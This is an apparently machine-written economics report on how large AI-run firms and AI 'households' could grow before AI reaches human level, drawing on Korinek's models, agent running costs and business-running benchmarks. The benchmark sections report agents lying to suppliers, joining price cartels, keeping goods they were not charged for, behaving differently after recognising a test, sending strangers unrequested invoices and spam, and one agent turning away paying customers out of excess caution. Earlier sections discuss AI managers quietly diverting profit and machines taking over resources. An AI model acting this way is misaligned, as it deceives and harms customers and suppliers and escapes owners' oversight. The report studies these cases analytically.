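# The economic size of AI-run firms and households before AI reaches human level

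## What counts as an AI-run firm or household, and how its size is measured

An AI-run firm is a business in which an AI makes both the day-to-day and the strategic decisions, whoever owns the business and whether or not it employs people. An AI household is an AI or group of AIs that in effect controls assets and decides how much to spend on itself and how much to save. Both ideas have become more practical as developers have turned to building agents, which take a general instruction, plan how to carry it out and then do so, buying and selling if necessary. AI systems already run a few small businesses with real money, and some economists, including Anton Korinek, model humans and machines in the same way, as entities that earn, spend and save.

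This report uses "the smallness claim" to mean the view that AI-run firms and households would stay a negligible part of the economy until AI reaches human level, because an AI that is worse than people at business will lose to them. If the claim is right, economic statistics will give little early warning of AI's rise, and wealth under AI control will pose little early danger. If it is wrong, the danger will come earlier, because AIs with obvious gaps in their abilities could already be buying computing power, labour and influence on a large scale, but anyone who tracked their share of the economy would have early warning as it grew.

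Size also affects how far trouble among AI traders would spread. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, expect that on the present course a vast economy of trading agents will emerge by accident, with a porous border between it and the human economy. As a warning, they cite the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that researchers generally attribute to automated trading. They write that how well anyone could seal off such an economy depends partly on the fraction of all economic activity that passes through it.

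### From AI as a tool to AI as an owner

A company can use a lot of AI and still be human-run. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, define AI agents as software that acts on behalf of human principals (the people or businesses that deploy it), and they expect these agents to send and receive money. A software company's programmers could have Codex, an agent that OpenAI released in May 2025, write all their code, and people would still choose the products, set the prices and decide whether to expand.

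In an AI-run firm with human owners, the AI makes those decisions. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test that would require this, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) uses the test as its example of a general instruction. An AI that passed would have picked the goods, priced them and dealt with the suppliers, but the person who put up the $100,000 would own the shop and the $1 million. The paper also cites OpenAI's five-stage scale of AI development, which ends with systems that can "function as entire entities". The scale measures ability and doesn't specify who owns the entity.

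If the AI in the same shop keeps the takings in a digital wallet to which no person holds the keys, pays for its own servers, and chooses how much of the rest to spend on new stock, it is an AI household, even if a company's name is still on the registration papers. In an earlier draft of their chapter, Hadfield and Koh describe a theoretical extreme, modelled by the economists Ely and Szentes. Machines in the model can make either consumer goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines multiply faster than one for one, and buyers cannot always tell them from sound ones. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants take over, all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero.

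Real cases may be hard to classify, because a human who owns a firm on paper may not own it in practice. Hadfield and Koh compare instructing an AI to writing an incomplete contract. The designer cannot foresee every case, so nobody can be sure what the finished system is optimising. An AI manager that quietly diverted part of the profit to extra computing power for itself would be, to that extent, an AI household inside a human-owned firm. Economists use the term agency rent for income that a manager keeps because the owner cannot fully monitor or control them.

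### Three meanings of parity

"Human level" is just as slippery. It can refer to a single task, to running a business, or to all work.

Parity on a single task is the easiest kind to establish, by comparing an AI's translations or price negotiations, for example, with a person's. An AI can reach parity on one task years before it does on another, and parity on individual tasks implies little about whether the AI could carry them out in sequence.

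Parity in management means that an AI runs a business as well as a competent human manager would, including in bad months. The AI does not have to do all the firm's work, since it can hire people for tasks it cannot do, such as packing boxes. Suleyman's test roughly measures whether an AI has reached this level, although one success would be weak evidence because luck affects retail results.

Parity in all work means that AI can do everything people do for pay, including physical work, at a competitive cost. A robot that folds laundry perfectly but costs $500 an hour to run does not meet this standard. Lower costs can also favour AI well before parity. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to hand over decisions that an agent makes no better than they would, or even somewhat worse, if this saves enough money and effort.

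The strength of the claim that AI-run firms will stay negligible until AI reaches human level depends on what "human level" means. If it means managing as well as people do, the claim is that these firms stay negligible for as long as AIs are worse managers than people. If it means matching people in all work, the claim is much bolder, because AI-run firms would have to stay negligible even after AIs had become good managers, for as long as people remained better or cheaper at some of the work.

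### Measuring size

Suppose an AI-run web shop sells $10 million of goods in a year. It pays other firms $9 million for stock, delivery, advertising and computing. It controls $2 million in cash and inventory, of which $1.5 million is borrowed. A person owns the whole business.

| Measure | What it counts | The example shop |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Everything customers pay in a year | $10 million |
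| Value added | Sales minus purchases from other firms | $1 million |
| Assets controlled | Everything the AI can put to use, including borrowed money | $2 million |
| Share of GDP | Value added divided by world output | About 8 parts in a billion |
| Share of wealth | Assets minus debts, divided by household wealth | About 1 part in a billion for the owner, nothing for the AI |

About 1.3 million such shops would produce 1% of world GDP. Their combined sales would equal 10% of world GDP, so comparing sales with GDP would overstate their share of output tenfold. Their combined net worth would be little more than 0.1% of the world's household wealth, and the AIs would own none of it.

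Sales overstate size most where firms trade heavily with one another, as AI agents might. Tomašev and colleagues imagine a robot that pays a second robot to run an errand, and the second robot pays a third agent for information on whether the price is fair. Total sales include the cost of that information twice, once when the third agent sells it and again in the price of the errand. Value added counts it only once, so the total value added by all producers is roughly GDP. But value added also depends on how a firm is organised. If the web shop bought its own servers instead of renting them, its value added would rise even though it sold the same things.

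A firm can also control far more assets than it owns. The bank UBS reports that it managed $4.8 trillion of wealth at the end of 2025, but that money belongs to its clients, who can move it elsewhere. An AI in the same position would have enormous assets under management, but its value added would be much smaller and consist mostly of fees, and it might have no wealth of its own.

The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output at $118.2 trillion in 2025 at market exchange rates and, as of April, projects $126.3 trillion for 2026. *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a chart from the data-graphics site Voronoi, puts the 2026 figure above $128 trillion, based on the IMF's October forecasts. Adjusted for differences in price levels between countries, the IMF's figure for 2025 is $210 trillion. Market rates are more suitable here because an AI-run firm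 has to pay for chips and cloud computing at world prices.

UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) sorts the adults of 56 markets into four bands by net worth. Their combined wealth was about $518 trillion at the end of 2025. UBS estimates that these markets hold over 92% of the world's household wealth, so the world total should be somewhat under $563 trillion. That is between four and five times a year's world GDP, though the ratio is only a guide to scale because wealth is measured at one date and GDP over a year.

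"Negligible" also needs a numerical threshold. A threshold of 1% would be about $1.3 trillion of value added a year for current world GDP, and about $5.2 trillion for the household wealth that UBS counts. A stricter threshold of 0.1% of GDP would still be about $128 billion a year, more than the annual output of dozens of countries.

World GDP and household wealth grow at different rates. In dollar terms, world GDP grew by about 6% in 2025, while UBS estimates that household wealth grew by 10.8%, a figure inflated by the weak dollar. If an AI-run firm's value added and an AI household's wealth had both grown by 8% that year, the firm's share of world GDP would have risen, while the household's share of world household wealth would have fallen.

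### Why AI companies' revenue is the wrong measure

The revenues of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the most visible numbers about AI's economic weight, measure what customers pay to use AI rather than the size of AI-run firms and households. They include most of what a law office pays for AI tools, even though lawyers run the office. They also undercount some AI-run firms. If the example shop spends $200,000 of its $9 million on an AI company's models, its $10 million business adds only $200,000 to that company's revenue. It may add nothing if it uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

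Adding up revenue across the whole industry counts some money twice. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish companies that build their own foundation models, the large general-purpose systems underneath most agents, from companies such as Harvey and Sierra that adapt other firms' models for particular uses. When a customer pays a company that adapts a model, and that company pays the model's builder, part of the customer's payment appears in both companies' revenue.

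AI revenue could boom without there being any AI-run firms, and AI-run firms could grow by using cheap models that earn little for the companies that made them.

### The smallness claim, step by step

The argument for the claim rests on three premises.

1. **An AI below human level earns less than its rivals.** The rivals include human-run firms that rent the same AI. They have everything the machine can offer, and people to step in where it falls short.
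2. **What earns less does not grow.** "Grow" here means gaining a share of the economy, since a firm can expand in dollars and still fall behind. A business with poor returns has less profit to put back into itself, and investors prefer to put their money elsewhere.
3. **AI-run entities start with almost nothing.** An AI has no inheritance and no savings from earlier work. A new AI-run firm begins with whatever stake its owner hands over, perhaps the $100,000 of Suleyman's test.

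If all three hold until parity, AI-run firms and households start tiny and cannot become large. The argument depends on the small start as well as the poor returns, because a firm that began with a tenth of the economy could lose share for years and still be enormous.

Those who doubt the claim point to compounding, reinvestment and concentrated capital. Profit put back into a business earns further profit, so an AI household that grew even slightly faster than the rest of the economy would eventually become large, however small it started. The dispute is then about how much time there is before AI reaches human level.

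An AI household that earns a lower return than a human one could still grow faster by reinvesting more of its income. People spend much of their income on living, whereas an AI only has to cover the computing power, energy and maintenance it needs to run. It might therefore put nearly all of its remaining income into new capital. An AI household that earned 5% on its assets after this upkeep and saved all of it would outgrow a human one that earned 8% and spent half.

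AI-run firms would not need to start small, because the owners of a company worth billions could put an AI in charge of it. Wealth is concentrated enough that a modest number of such decisions would matter. UBS finds that the 1.5% of adults with more than $1 million hold 48% of the wealth in its sample. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI-run firms might also grow larger than human-run ones, because the frictions that limit the growth of ordinary firms, such as slow communication and the need to monitor staff who would rather not work, seem to them "intrinsic to humans but not to AI". A firm of agents could also learn from its own production data and copy each improvement to every agent, so that its costs fall as it expands. But an owner who appoints an AI manager still owns the firm, so the AI has no wealth of its own unless it finds a way to keep some of the profit.

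## When an AI can pay for its own upkeep

An AI makes no profit for itself or its owner until it earns more than it costs to run. It can do that while being much worse than people at every task, as long as it is cheap enough. In his 2018 conference slides, *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, the economist Anton Korinek worked out how cheap it would have to be.

### People and machines on the same footing

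Economists usually treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in. In Korinek's model, both absorb resources, supply labour and multiply if they absorb enough. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek told the Darden School of Business, and these two kinds of consumption serve the same economic function.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | Total output in one period, all of it a single good |
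| T | Something useful in fixed supply, such as land or energy |
| L_h, L_m | The number of humans and of machines |
| A_h, A_m | The productivity of one human and of one machine |
| α | The share of output that goes to whoever owns T, between 0 and 1 |
| s_h, s_m | The upkeep of one human and of one machine |

Output is

Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

The bracket adds human and machine labour together. The exponent 1−α captures the diminishing returns that occur as more workers share the same land. If α is 0.3, doubling the labour raises output by only 62%.

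Upkeep is the amount each member of a kind of entity must absorb for that kind's numbers to hold steady. Each kind has a growth function, which gives next period's numbers from what each member absorbs now. In a later version of the talk, *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (2019), Korinek's simple rule for poor countries is that if people get only 80% of their upkeep, the population ends up a fifth smaller than it would otherwise have been. In a steady state, total output exactly covers everyone's upkeep, so s_h L_h + s_m L_m = Y.

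### The threshold

Many steady states are possible, with different mixes of people and machines. Korinek first looks for the one that is best for humans, meaning the one that supports the most people, and asks whether it includes any machines. The slides give the answer without the algebra, which is short if T is set to 1.

1. Without machines, the population grows until output only just covers its upkeep: s_h L_h = (A_h L_h)^(1−α). Dividing both sides by A_h L_h gives s_h/A_h = (A_h L_h)^(−α).
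2. Adding one machine to this economy raises output by (1−α) A_m (A_h L_h)^(−α), the machine's marginal product.
3. By step 1, that equals (1−α) A_m s_h/A_h.
4. The machine is worth having only if this exceeds its upkeep, s_m. Otherwise it eats more than it adds, and the economy can support fewer people.

So the steady state that is best for humans has no machines if

(1−α) A_m/s_m < A_h/s_h

Each side is productivity divided by upkeep, so whether a machine passes depends on how much it produces per unit of upkeep, not on its ability alone.

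The factor 1−α makes the test somewhat harder for machines. In the economy without machines, people collect land rent as well as wages, so they can live on more than the last worker adds to output. A machine has to cover its upkeep from its labour alone. If α is 0.3, it needs about 1.43 times a person's productivity per unit of upkeep to pass.

A machine therefore doesn't have to match human ability to pass the test, and matching it isn't enough. A machine as productive as a person, with the same upkeep, fails. So does one that is twice as productive but has three times the upkeep.

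The same logic applies to horses. In the 2019 slides, Korinek describes humans and horses as living in symbiosis for centuries, until tractors made horses useless in farming. A horse could still pull as much as before, but its work no longer paid for its feed.

### A machine a tenth as good as a person

Suppose that α is 0.3, and that a machine is a tenth as productive as a person and needs a twentieth of the upkeep. Its productivity per unit of upkeep is then twice a person's, and 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, which is more than 1, so it can pay for its own upkeep. With the same upkeep, it could still do so if its productivity were anywhere above about 7% of a person's.

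The formulas also give the size of the resulting economy. The table sets both population and output to 1 for the economy without machines. The wage is the marginal product of a person's labour divided by what that person needs to live.

| Steady state | People | Machines | Output | Share of output that machines absorb | Wage as a share of human upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0% | 70% |
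| Best for humans, machine upkeep 1/20 | 1.3 | 17.5 | 2.2 | 40% | 50% |
| Best for humans, machine upkeep 1/40 | 4.4 | 265 | 11.1 | 60% | 25% |

In the second row, machines that are a tenth as good as people do 57% of the work and absorb 40% of output. The economy supports about a third more people, and in that sense they are better off. But their wages now cover only half of their upkeep, and rent on the land covers the rest.

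This is a clear counterexample to the idea that machines must stay economically negligible until they match people. It is a weaker counterexample to the smallness claim, because Korinek's economy has no firms or managers, so all 17.5 machines could be tools in businesses that people run. For AI-run firms to account for part of that 40%, AIs would also have to be good enough at management, or cheap enough to make up for being bad at it.

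### "Emancipated but broke"

In that second row, the machines absorb only their upkeep, which equals their marginal product, and people get their wages and all the rent. Korinek gives two interpretations. In one, humans own everything, including the machines, and pay for their maintenance as a farmer pays for a horse's feed. In the other, the machines are "emancipated but broke": they are free and sell their labour at the going rate, but they spend all their income on upkeep and own none of the land.

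The quantities are the same under both interpretations, so a statistician who saw only output and spending could not tell them apart. In this report's terms, the machines in the second interpretation are AI households with no wealth, yet they could account for 40% of spending. Korinek (2018), in *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity*, makes a related distinction between property rights and who actually decides where resources go.

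Korinek has also tried to estimate machine absorption from national accounts. The 2019 slides count investment as what machines absorb. In mid-2018, US investment was $3.6 trillion a year, or 18% of GDP, compared with 68% for household consumption. That figure includes tractors as well as computers, so it is not a measure of AI. Korinek still thought it was far too low, because companies record most of their AI spending as a running cost, which national accounts subtract when calculating GDP.

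### Machines that own land

Korinek calls the set of all efficient combinations of people and machines that the economy can sustain the "dynamic Malthusian frontier", after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until the food supply limits it. The frontier is a curve with the steady state that is best for humans at one end and the steady state that is best for machines at the other. In between, people and machines each own their labour and share the ownership of T.

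With the example's numbers, the machines' end of the frontier has no people. About 101 machines produce roughly five times the output of the economy without machines, and they use all of it for their own upkeep. A person looking for work there would earn 35% of what it takes to live. Korinek uses this case to reject the idea, which the slides call a fallacy, that "humans are necessary to provide demand for goods". Machines also create demand, because they need power, chips and repairs. Ely and Szentes's "mutant" machines bring about a similar economy by reproducing faster than the rest, whereas Korinek's only need to own the land.

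In the September 2018 version of the talk *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek lists several forces that would move an economy along the frontier. Within the market, they are the wealth that AIs start with and the wealth they build up, perhaps because they are more productive or more patient than people. Outside the market, they include brute force and the rents that machines extract by being cleverer, as when an AI manager keeps some of the owner's profit. Korinek gives computer viruses as an example of programs that already take resources without buying them.

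Korinek then assumes that machine productivity keeps growing. The January slides call the result the "Iron Law of Population": the marginal product of human labour and the number of humans both fall towards zero, with three exceptions.

In the first case, humans stay at the end of the frontier that is best for them, because AIs have no property rights. In the one-good example, wages would still fall towards zero, but people would live on a growing income from rent.

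The second condition is that AIs have no use for any of the fixed resources that human goods require. This looks hard to satisfy. A data centre doesn't need topsoil, but the solar farm that powers it can occupy land that would otherwise grow food.

The third is that AIs need something that can't be made without human labour. The simple formula rules this out because it adds human and AI labour together, so enough machines can always replace a person. When tasks depend on one another, as real tasks often do, machines can't always replace people.

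The slides don't prove the law, which seems to require that machines keep acquiring the fixed resource. People who permanently kept a tenth of the land could always work it themselves, and by Korinek's formula it would support a tenth as many people as the whole economy would without machines. A "human reservation" of restricted property rights, one of the policies in the September slides, would work much like this. The danger to people in this model is losing the land, because cheap machines push wages below subsistence.

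### How far to trust the model

The additive formula is the most doubtful assumption for the period before parity. It implies that ten machines, each a tenth as productive as a person, can replace one person at any task. But ten bad negotiators cannot replace a good one, and if a firm needs even one task done that its AI cannot do, buying more copies will not help.

The threshold also comes from comparing steady states, so it gives no dates. The model's economy might take two years or two centuries to fill up with machines, and tracing its path over time requires a growth model such as Robin Hanson's. The model has only one good, so machines and people cannot consume different things. It also assumes that people multiply until they are on the edge of subsistence, which people in rich countries do not do.

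The threshold seems never to have appeared in a published paper. The January slides contain it, but the September version replaces the specific formula with a general one and renames the curve the absorption frontier. The nearest written successor is *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), in which Korinek writes output as Y = A F(K, L + M), where A is now the general level of technology, K is ordinary capital, L is human labour and M is machines. That paper assumes AI that can already do any cognitive work a person can, with robots soon matching people at physical work, so it doesn't cover the earlier period to which the smallness claim applies. It also drops the fixed factor, so capital and machines can both accumulate without limit and nothing restricts growth as land does in the 2018 version.

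Despite most of these objections, a machine still pays its way if its marginal product exceeds its upkeep. Where wages are well above subsistence, this condition is easier to meet than Korinek's threshold, because the AI competes with a worker's wage rather than the cost of keeping a person alive. If AI labour can substitute for human labour, an AI pays its way when its productivity, as a fraction of a worker's, exceeds its running cost as a fraction of the worker's wage. For example, an AI that costs a fifth of the wage to run must do more than a fifth of the worker's work.

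### What an agent costs to run for a day

Electricity is a tiny part of upkeep. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives June 2026 results for NVIDIA's GB300 chips, which ran about 61,400 agents at once on a megawatt of power. That is 16 watts per agent, about as much as a bright LED bulb, or 4 cents a day if power costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. The older H200 chips ran 2,600 agents per megawatt. According to NVIDIA, the agents in the benchmark worked through recorded coding jobs at a set minimum speed, using the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

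Chips cost more than power. Each GB300 in the test served about 57 agents, so at an assumed rent of $5 an hour per chip, each agent's share is about $2 a day.

Agents that operate a computer as an office worker does are much more expensive. Zhao Ying (赵颖), in *Agent经济学拐点* ("The turning point in agent economics"), reports an August 2026 estimate by Fabrizio Serafini, an investor at the venture-capital firm a16z, that they cost $6 to $8 an hour, within a wider range of $3 to $15. Running one continuously at $6 to $8 an hour costs roughly $145 to $190 a day. Comparable workers cost about $10 an hour in India and $30 to $45 in the United States, including overheads. By the break-even rule, such an agent has to do only 13% to 27% as much per hour as the American worker, but 60% to 80% as much as the Indian one. The best model completed 85% of the tasks in a standard test of computer use, against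 about 72% for people, although Serafini warns that office processes need every step to succeed.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by the group Epoch AI, provides the basis for a rough figure for the most capable models. It estimates that the computing hardware produced over two years could run enough top-tier agents nonstop to match the hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, which implies about 33 million to 167 million agents. It also estimates that a fifth of this computing power would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year at the prices AI companies now charge developers. Dividing that revenue by a fifth of the agents gives about $200 to $2,200 a day per agent. Even the low end is about a hundred times the rented-chip figure.

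*Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) describes heavy users with even higher bills, of more than $150,000 a month, who often run several agents at once. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at NVIDIA, said that computing cost his team far more than its employees did. These people use AI as a tool, but an AI household that used as much computing would face the same bill.

The amount of capital an AI needs to live off its returns depends heavily on which of these figures applies. At a return of 5% a year, it needs about $15,000 to cover upkeep of $2 a day, and about $1.5 million to cover $200 a day. Suleyman's $100,000 would more than support the first AI, but the second would spend it all in about 18 months unless it also earned money by working.

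### How fast upkeep is falling

The cost of upkeep for an AI of fixed ability is falling rapidly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

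At that rate, an AI that costs $200 a day would cost about $15 a day after a year and little more than $1 after two. Even an AI that started far below Korinek's threshold would therefore soon cross it. For example, an AI that is a hundredth as productive as a person, with half the upkeep, misses the threshold by a factor of about 70. It would cross it in 20 months even if its abilities did not improve.

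Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics. The decline is fastest at first, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up. Estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) vary even more, from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

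The prices buyers see have fallen much less than 13-fold. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that, adjusted for quality, they fell by about half each year. The gap probably arises partly because Zhu follows prices across the market, while Roodman and Bye follow only the cheapest model that reaches each score. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models reason at greater length and use more tokens, the small chunks of text by which companies charge. The quality adjustment is sensitive to the choice of tests, though. Leaving out tests whose answers may have leaked into training data changed the estimated yearly rate by 0.49 log points, a large change relative to the estimate of 0.73.

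An AI in business cannot simply keep running last year's model and pocket the savings if its rivals are using this year's. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running the most advanced models has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, even as any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. An AI that sorts invoices can spend less on upkeep over time because the invoices get no harder, but one that trades against other AIs may have to buy the best model available, which would raise its upkeep.

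Chip shortages could also raise costs. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Scarce chips would then act like land in Korinek's model, at least until chip production caught up with demand, and much of what AIs earned would go to chip owners as rent.

Cheaper upkeep may not leave an AI with more to save. Its competitors' costs fall too, and if they cut their prices, customers get the benefit. In Korinek's example, halving the machines' upkeep multiplies their number by 15, and each still earns exactly what it costs to run.

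## What AI-run businesses earn in tests and in trade

Since 2025, several companies have put AI agents in charge of small businesses, some simulated and some real, and published the results. In simulations, agents have made thousands of dollars. Every real firm that agents founded in these trials lost money. Agents that started with existing customers have sometimes done better, but the evidence is limited and comes mostly from companies with an interest in the outcome.

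### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave in business, gives each agent $500, a simulated vending machine in San Francisco and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. The agent looks for suppliers online, emails them to order stock, moves goods from a storeroom to the machine and sets the prices. The site costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or try to switch the goods, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the test mainly measures reliability over a long period, which makes sense because a run takes thousands of messages.

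In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, and the best score had been rising by about $822 a month. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it with $16,484, according to a Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) ("AI runs a vending machine for a year; Claude guesses it is in an exam and comes 12th"). Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make roughly $63,000, about four times as much.

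The score leaves out the cost of running the model. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives that cost for three models at the prices developers pay, so readers can subtract it from the score.

| Model | Final balance | Computing cost for the year | Gain after computing and the $500 stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
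| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

All three earn many times what they cost to run. Astra's computing costs slightly more than the site, which comes to $730 a year. GPT-6 Sol earns about 134 times its running costs.

These gains are a poor measure of the return on capital. Astra's balance grew 31-fold, but the fictional company that employs the agent supplies the machine and the storeroom. A single machine can also sell only a limited number of drinks, so most of the money is in the bank by the end of the year, and an agent that started with $500,000 would not finish with $15 million.

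Competition also reduces earnings. In Vending-Bench Arena, another version of the test, several agents run vending machines at the same location. When Andon Labs had three models compete in four games, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, 27% less than it made alone. Compared with their own solo results, xAI's Grok 4.7 made 25% less and Opus 5.5 made 12% less. All three still finished with much more money than they started with.

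Some of the income came from conduct that could get a real business sued. In one run, Opus 5.5 lied to a new supplier about its previous distributor's prices, quoting about 79% of what it had really paid. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. The older Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games. A real supplier that discovered such conduct might stop delivering, so the simulated profits could be too high. But an agent doesn't need to cheat to do well at this test, because GPT-6 Astra did well and Andon Labs never saw it lie.

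A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 worked out that it was in a simulation and recalled from the research paper about the simulation that every product had a reference price and a fixed sensitivity to price changes. It suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It placed small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and bargained weakly, paying 40% more than necessary for the same goods. It came 12th, with $9,628. According to 新智元, Andon Labs said that caution explained only part of the poor result and that Fable also had trouble keeping track of things.

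Business skill doesn't always rise with general ability. Opus 5.5 made less money than Opus 5, and Opus 4.8 had shown a similar drop earlier in the year. In a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson linked the earlier drop to Anthropic's decision to remove part of the model's training meant to develop business skills. If Petersson is right, how well AIs run firms depends partly on whether developers choose to train them for it.

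Newer simulations cover more of a manager's job. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), an agent runs a start-up for 500 simulated days. It can observe only part of the market, which keeps changing, and the effects of its decisions may not show up until much later. Vending-Bench 2 has these difficulties to a small extent, but its agent already knows what business it is in and where its customers are.

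### Founding a real business

In December 2026, Andon Labs published the results of a trial in which AIs, like real founders, had to come up with their own business ideas and sell to real customers. The trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), is the closest so far to Suleyman's test, though the AIs had a hundredth of the money and a little over three days instead of a few months.

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), three models founded five businesses each. Each business got $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, email and a browser. The agents could create other agents to help them, but they could not use human help or contact strangers to seek customers. They had to give refunds readily, deliver within 24 hours and offer something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on November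 30 and ran for 77 hours.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 | $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money. Together they spent about $3,570 to bring in $826, and that leaves out computing.

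Astra ranked first by profit because it did the least. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, refused to agree to any website's terms of service for a business, and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away people who wanted to pay. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) ("AI opens 15 real companies: 77 hours, 12 orders, no profits") reports Andon Labs' explanation that Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy, though more out of pessimism than from data. All 15 businesses lost money, so leaving the $1,000 in the bank would have been more profitable than running any of them.

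Claude's funeral-programme business took in $338 from two sales and lost $503, so it must have spent about $840. Its Rescheck Desk business, which sold builders the energy-code reports they need for permits, took in $316 from four sales and lost $134. Rescheck Desk earned back about 70 cents of every dollar it spent, the best ratio of the 15.

Every sale in the trial came through Google Ads. Of the people who clicked on one of Claude's ads, 1.7% bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business, according to Faisal. If Claude had reached 4% with the same advertising, its five businesses would have taken in about $1,640 and spent about $1,710, nearly breaking even before computing costs. This rough estimate is based on 11 sales and assumes that serving the extra customers would have cost nothing. The 4% figure also covers firms that have had years to collect reviews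 and improve their websites.

Several features of the trial put the agents at a disadvantage. Businesses pay for set-up and their first advertising up front, while repeat customers and word of mouth take longer than 77 hours to arrive. The ban on approaching strangers ruled out a common way for small firms to find their first customers. The delivery rule excluded most products that someone has to make or ship. But the agents also had help, because Andon Labs set up the banking and payments in advance, which a real founder has to do alone.

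An earlier trial suggests what happens without the ban. In August 2026, Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests agents, gave seven models $300 each, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours, and told them to make as much money as they could. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the models sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing, apart from $5 that one of them paid itself. Their websites drew 11 genuine visitors.

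Two of the agents used tactics that would ruin a firm in the long run. Qwen 3.8, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, offered to audit people's software. When its email providers blocked it for sending too much, it used the payment company Stripe to send 50 strangers invoices of $49 to $599, totalling $12,350, for work they hadn't requested. Grok 4.5 collected job seekers' addresses from an online forum and emailed them so often about its CV-writing service that one started a public thread about the spam. Grok also sent $81 in unrequested invoices. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices, so it is unknown whether any recipients would have paid.

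Being free to contact strangers therefore didn't help these agents, though they ran on older models than the agents in MMM-Bench and had less than a third as much money. Almost every agent also chose to sleep for most of the trial, one for more than 40 hours in a row.

Bottleneck Labs did count computing. Its agents spent about $360 on their businesses and $2,800 on computing, which came to roughly $133 per agent per day. If the MMM-Bench agents used computing at a similar rate, their true losses were more than three times the published ones.

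*New business ideas*, from the newsletter ebizfacts, reports that Nat Eliason told an agent called Felix to invent and sell a product that it could make entirely by itself, and that the resulting business made $177,000. This may well be true, but it is weak evidence about the average AI-founded firm, because people rarely tell newsletters about agents that lost money. Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs, by contrast, published the results of every business in their trials. It is also unclear how much of the $177,000 was profit, or how much Eliason's reputation and the novelty of an AI entrepreneur helped sales.

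### The office shop, the store and the café

The longest-running real business in these trials began as a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, in charge of the shop's stock, prices and solvency. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their cost.

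In a second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius better tools, including reminders and payment links that let it collect money before ordering goods. It also added a second AI agent, called Seymour Cash, to manage Claudius and set its targets. Claudius moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and the business expanded to New York and London. The Decoder reported that the business was profitable by the end of this phase and that weeks with negative margins had mostly stopped. Because the models, tools and management all changed, the experiment can't show which of them improved the results.

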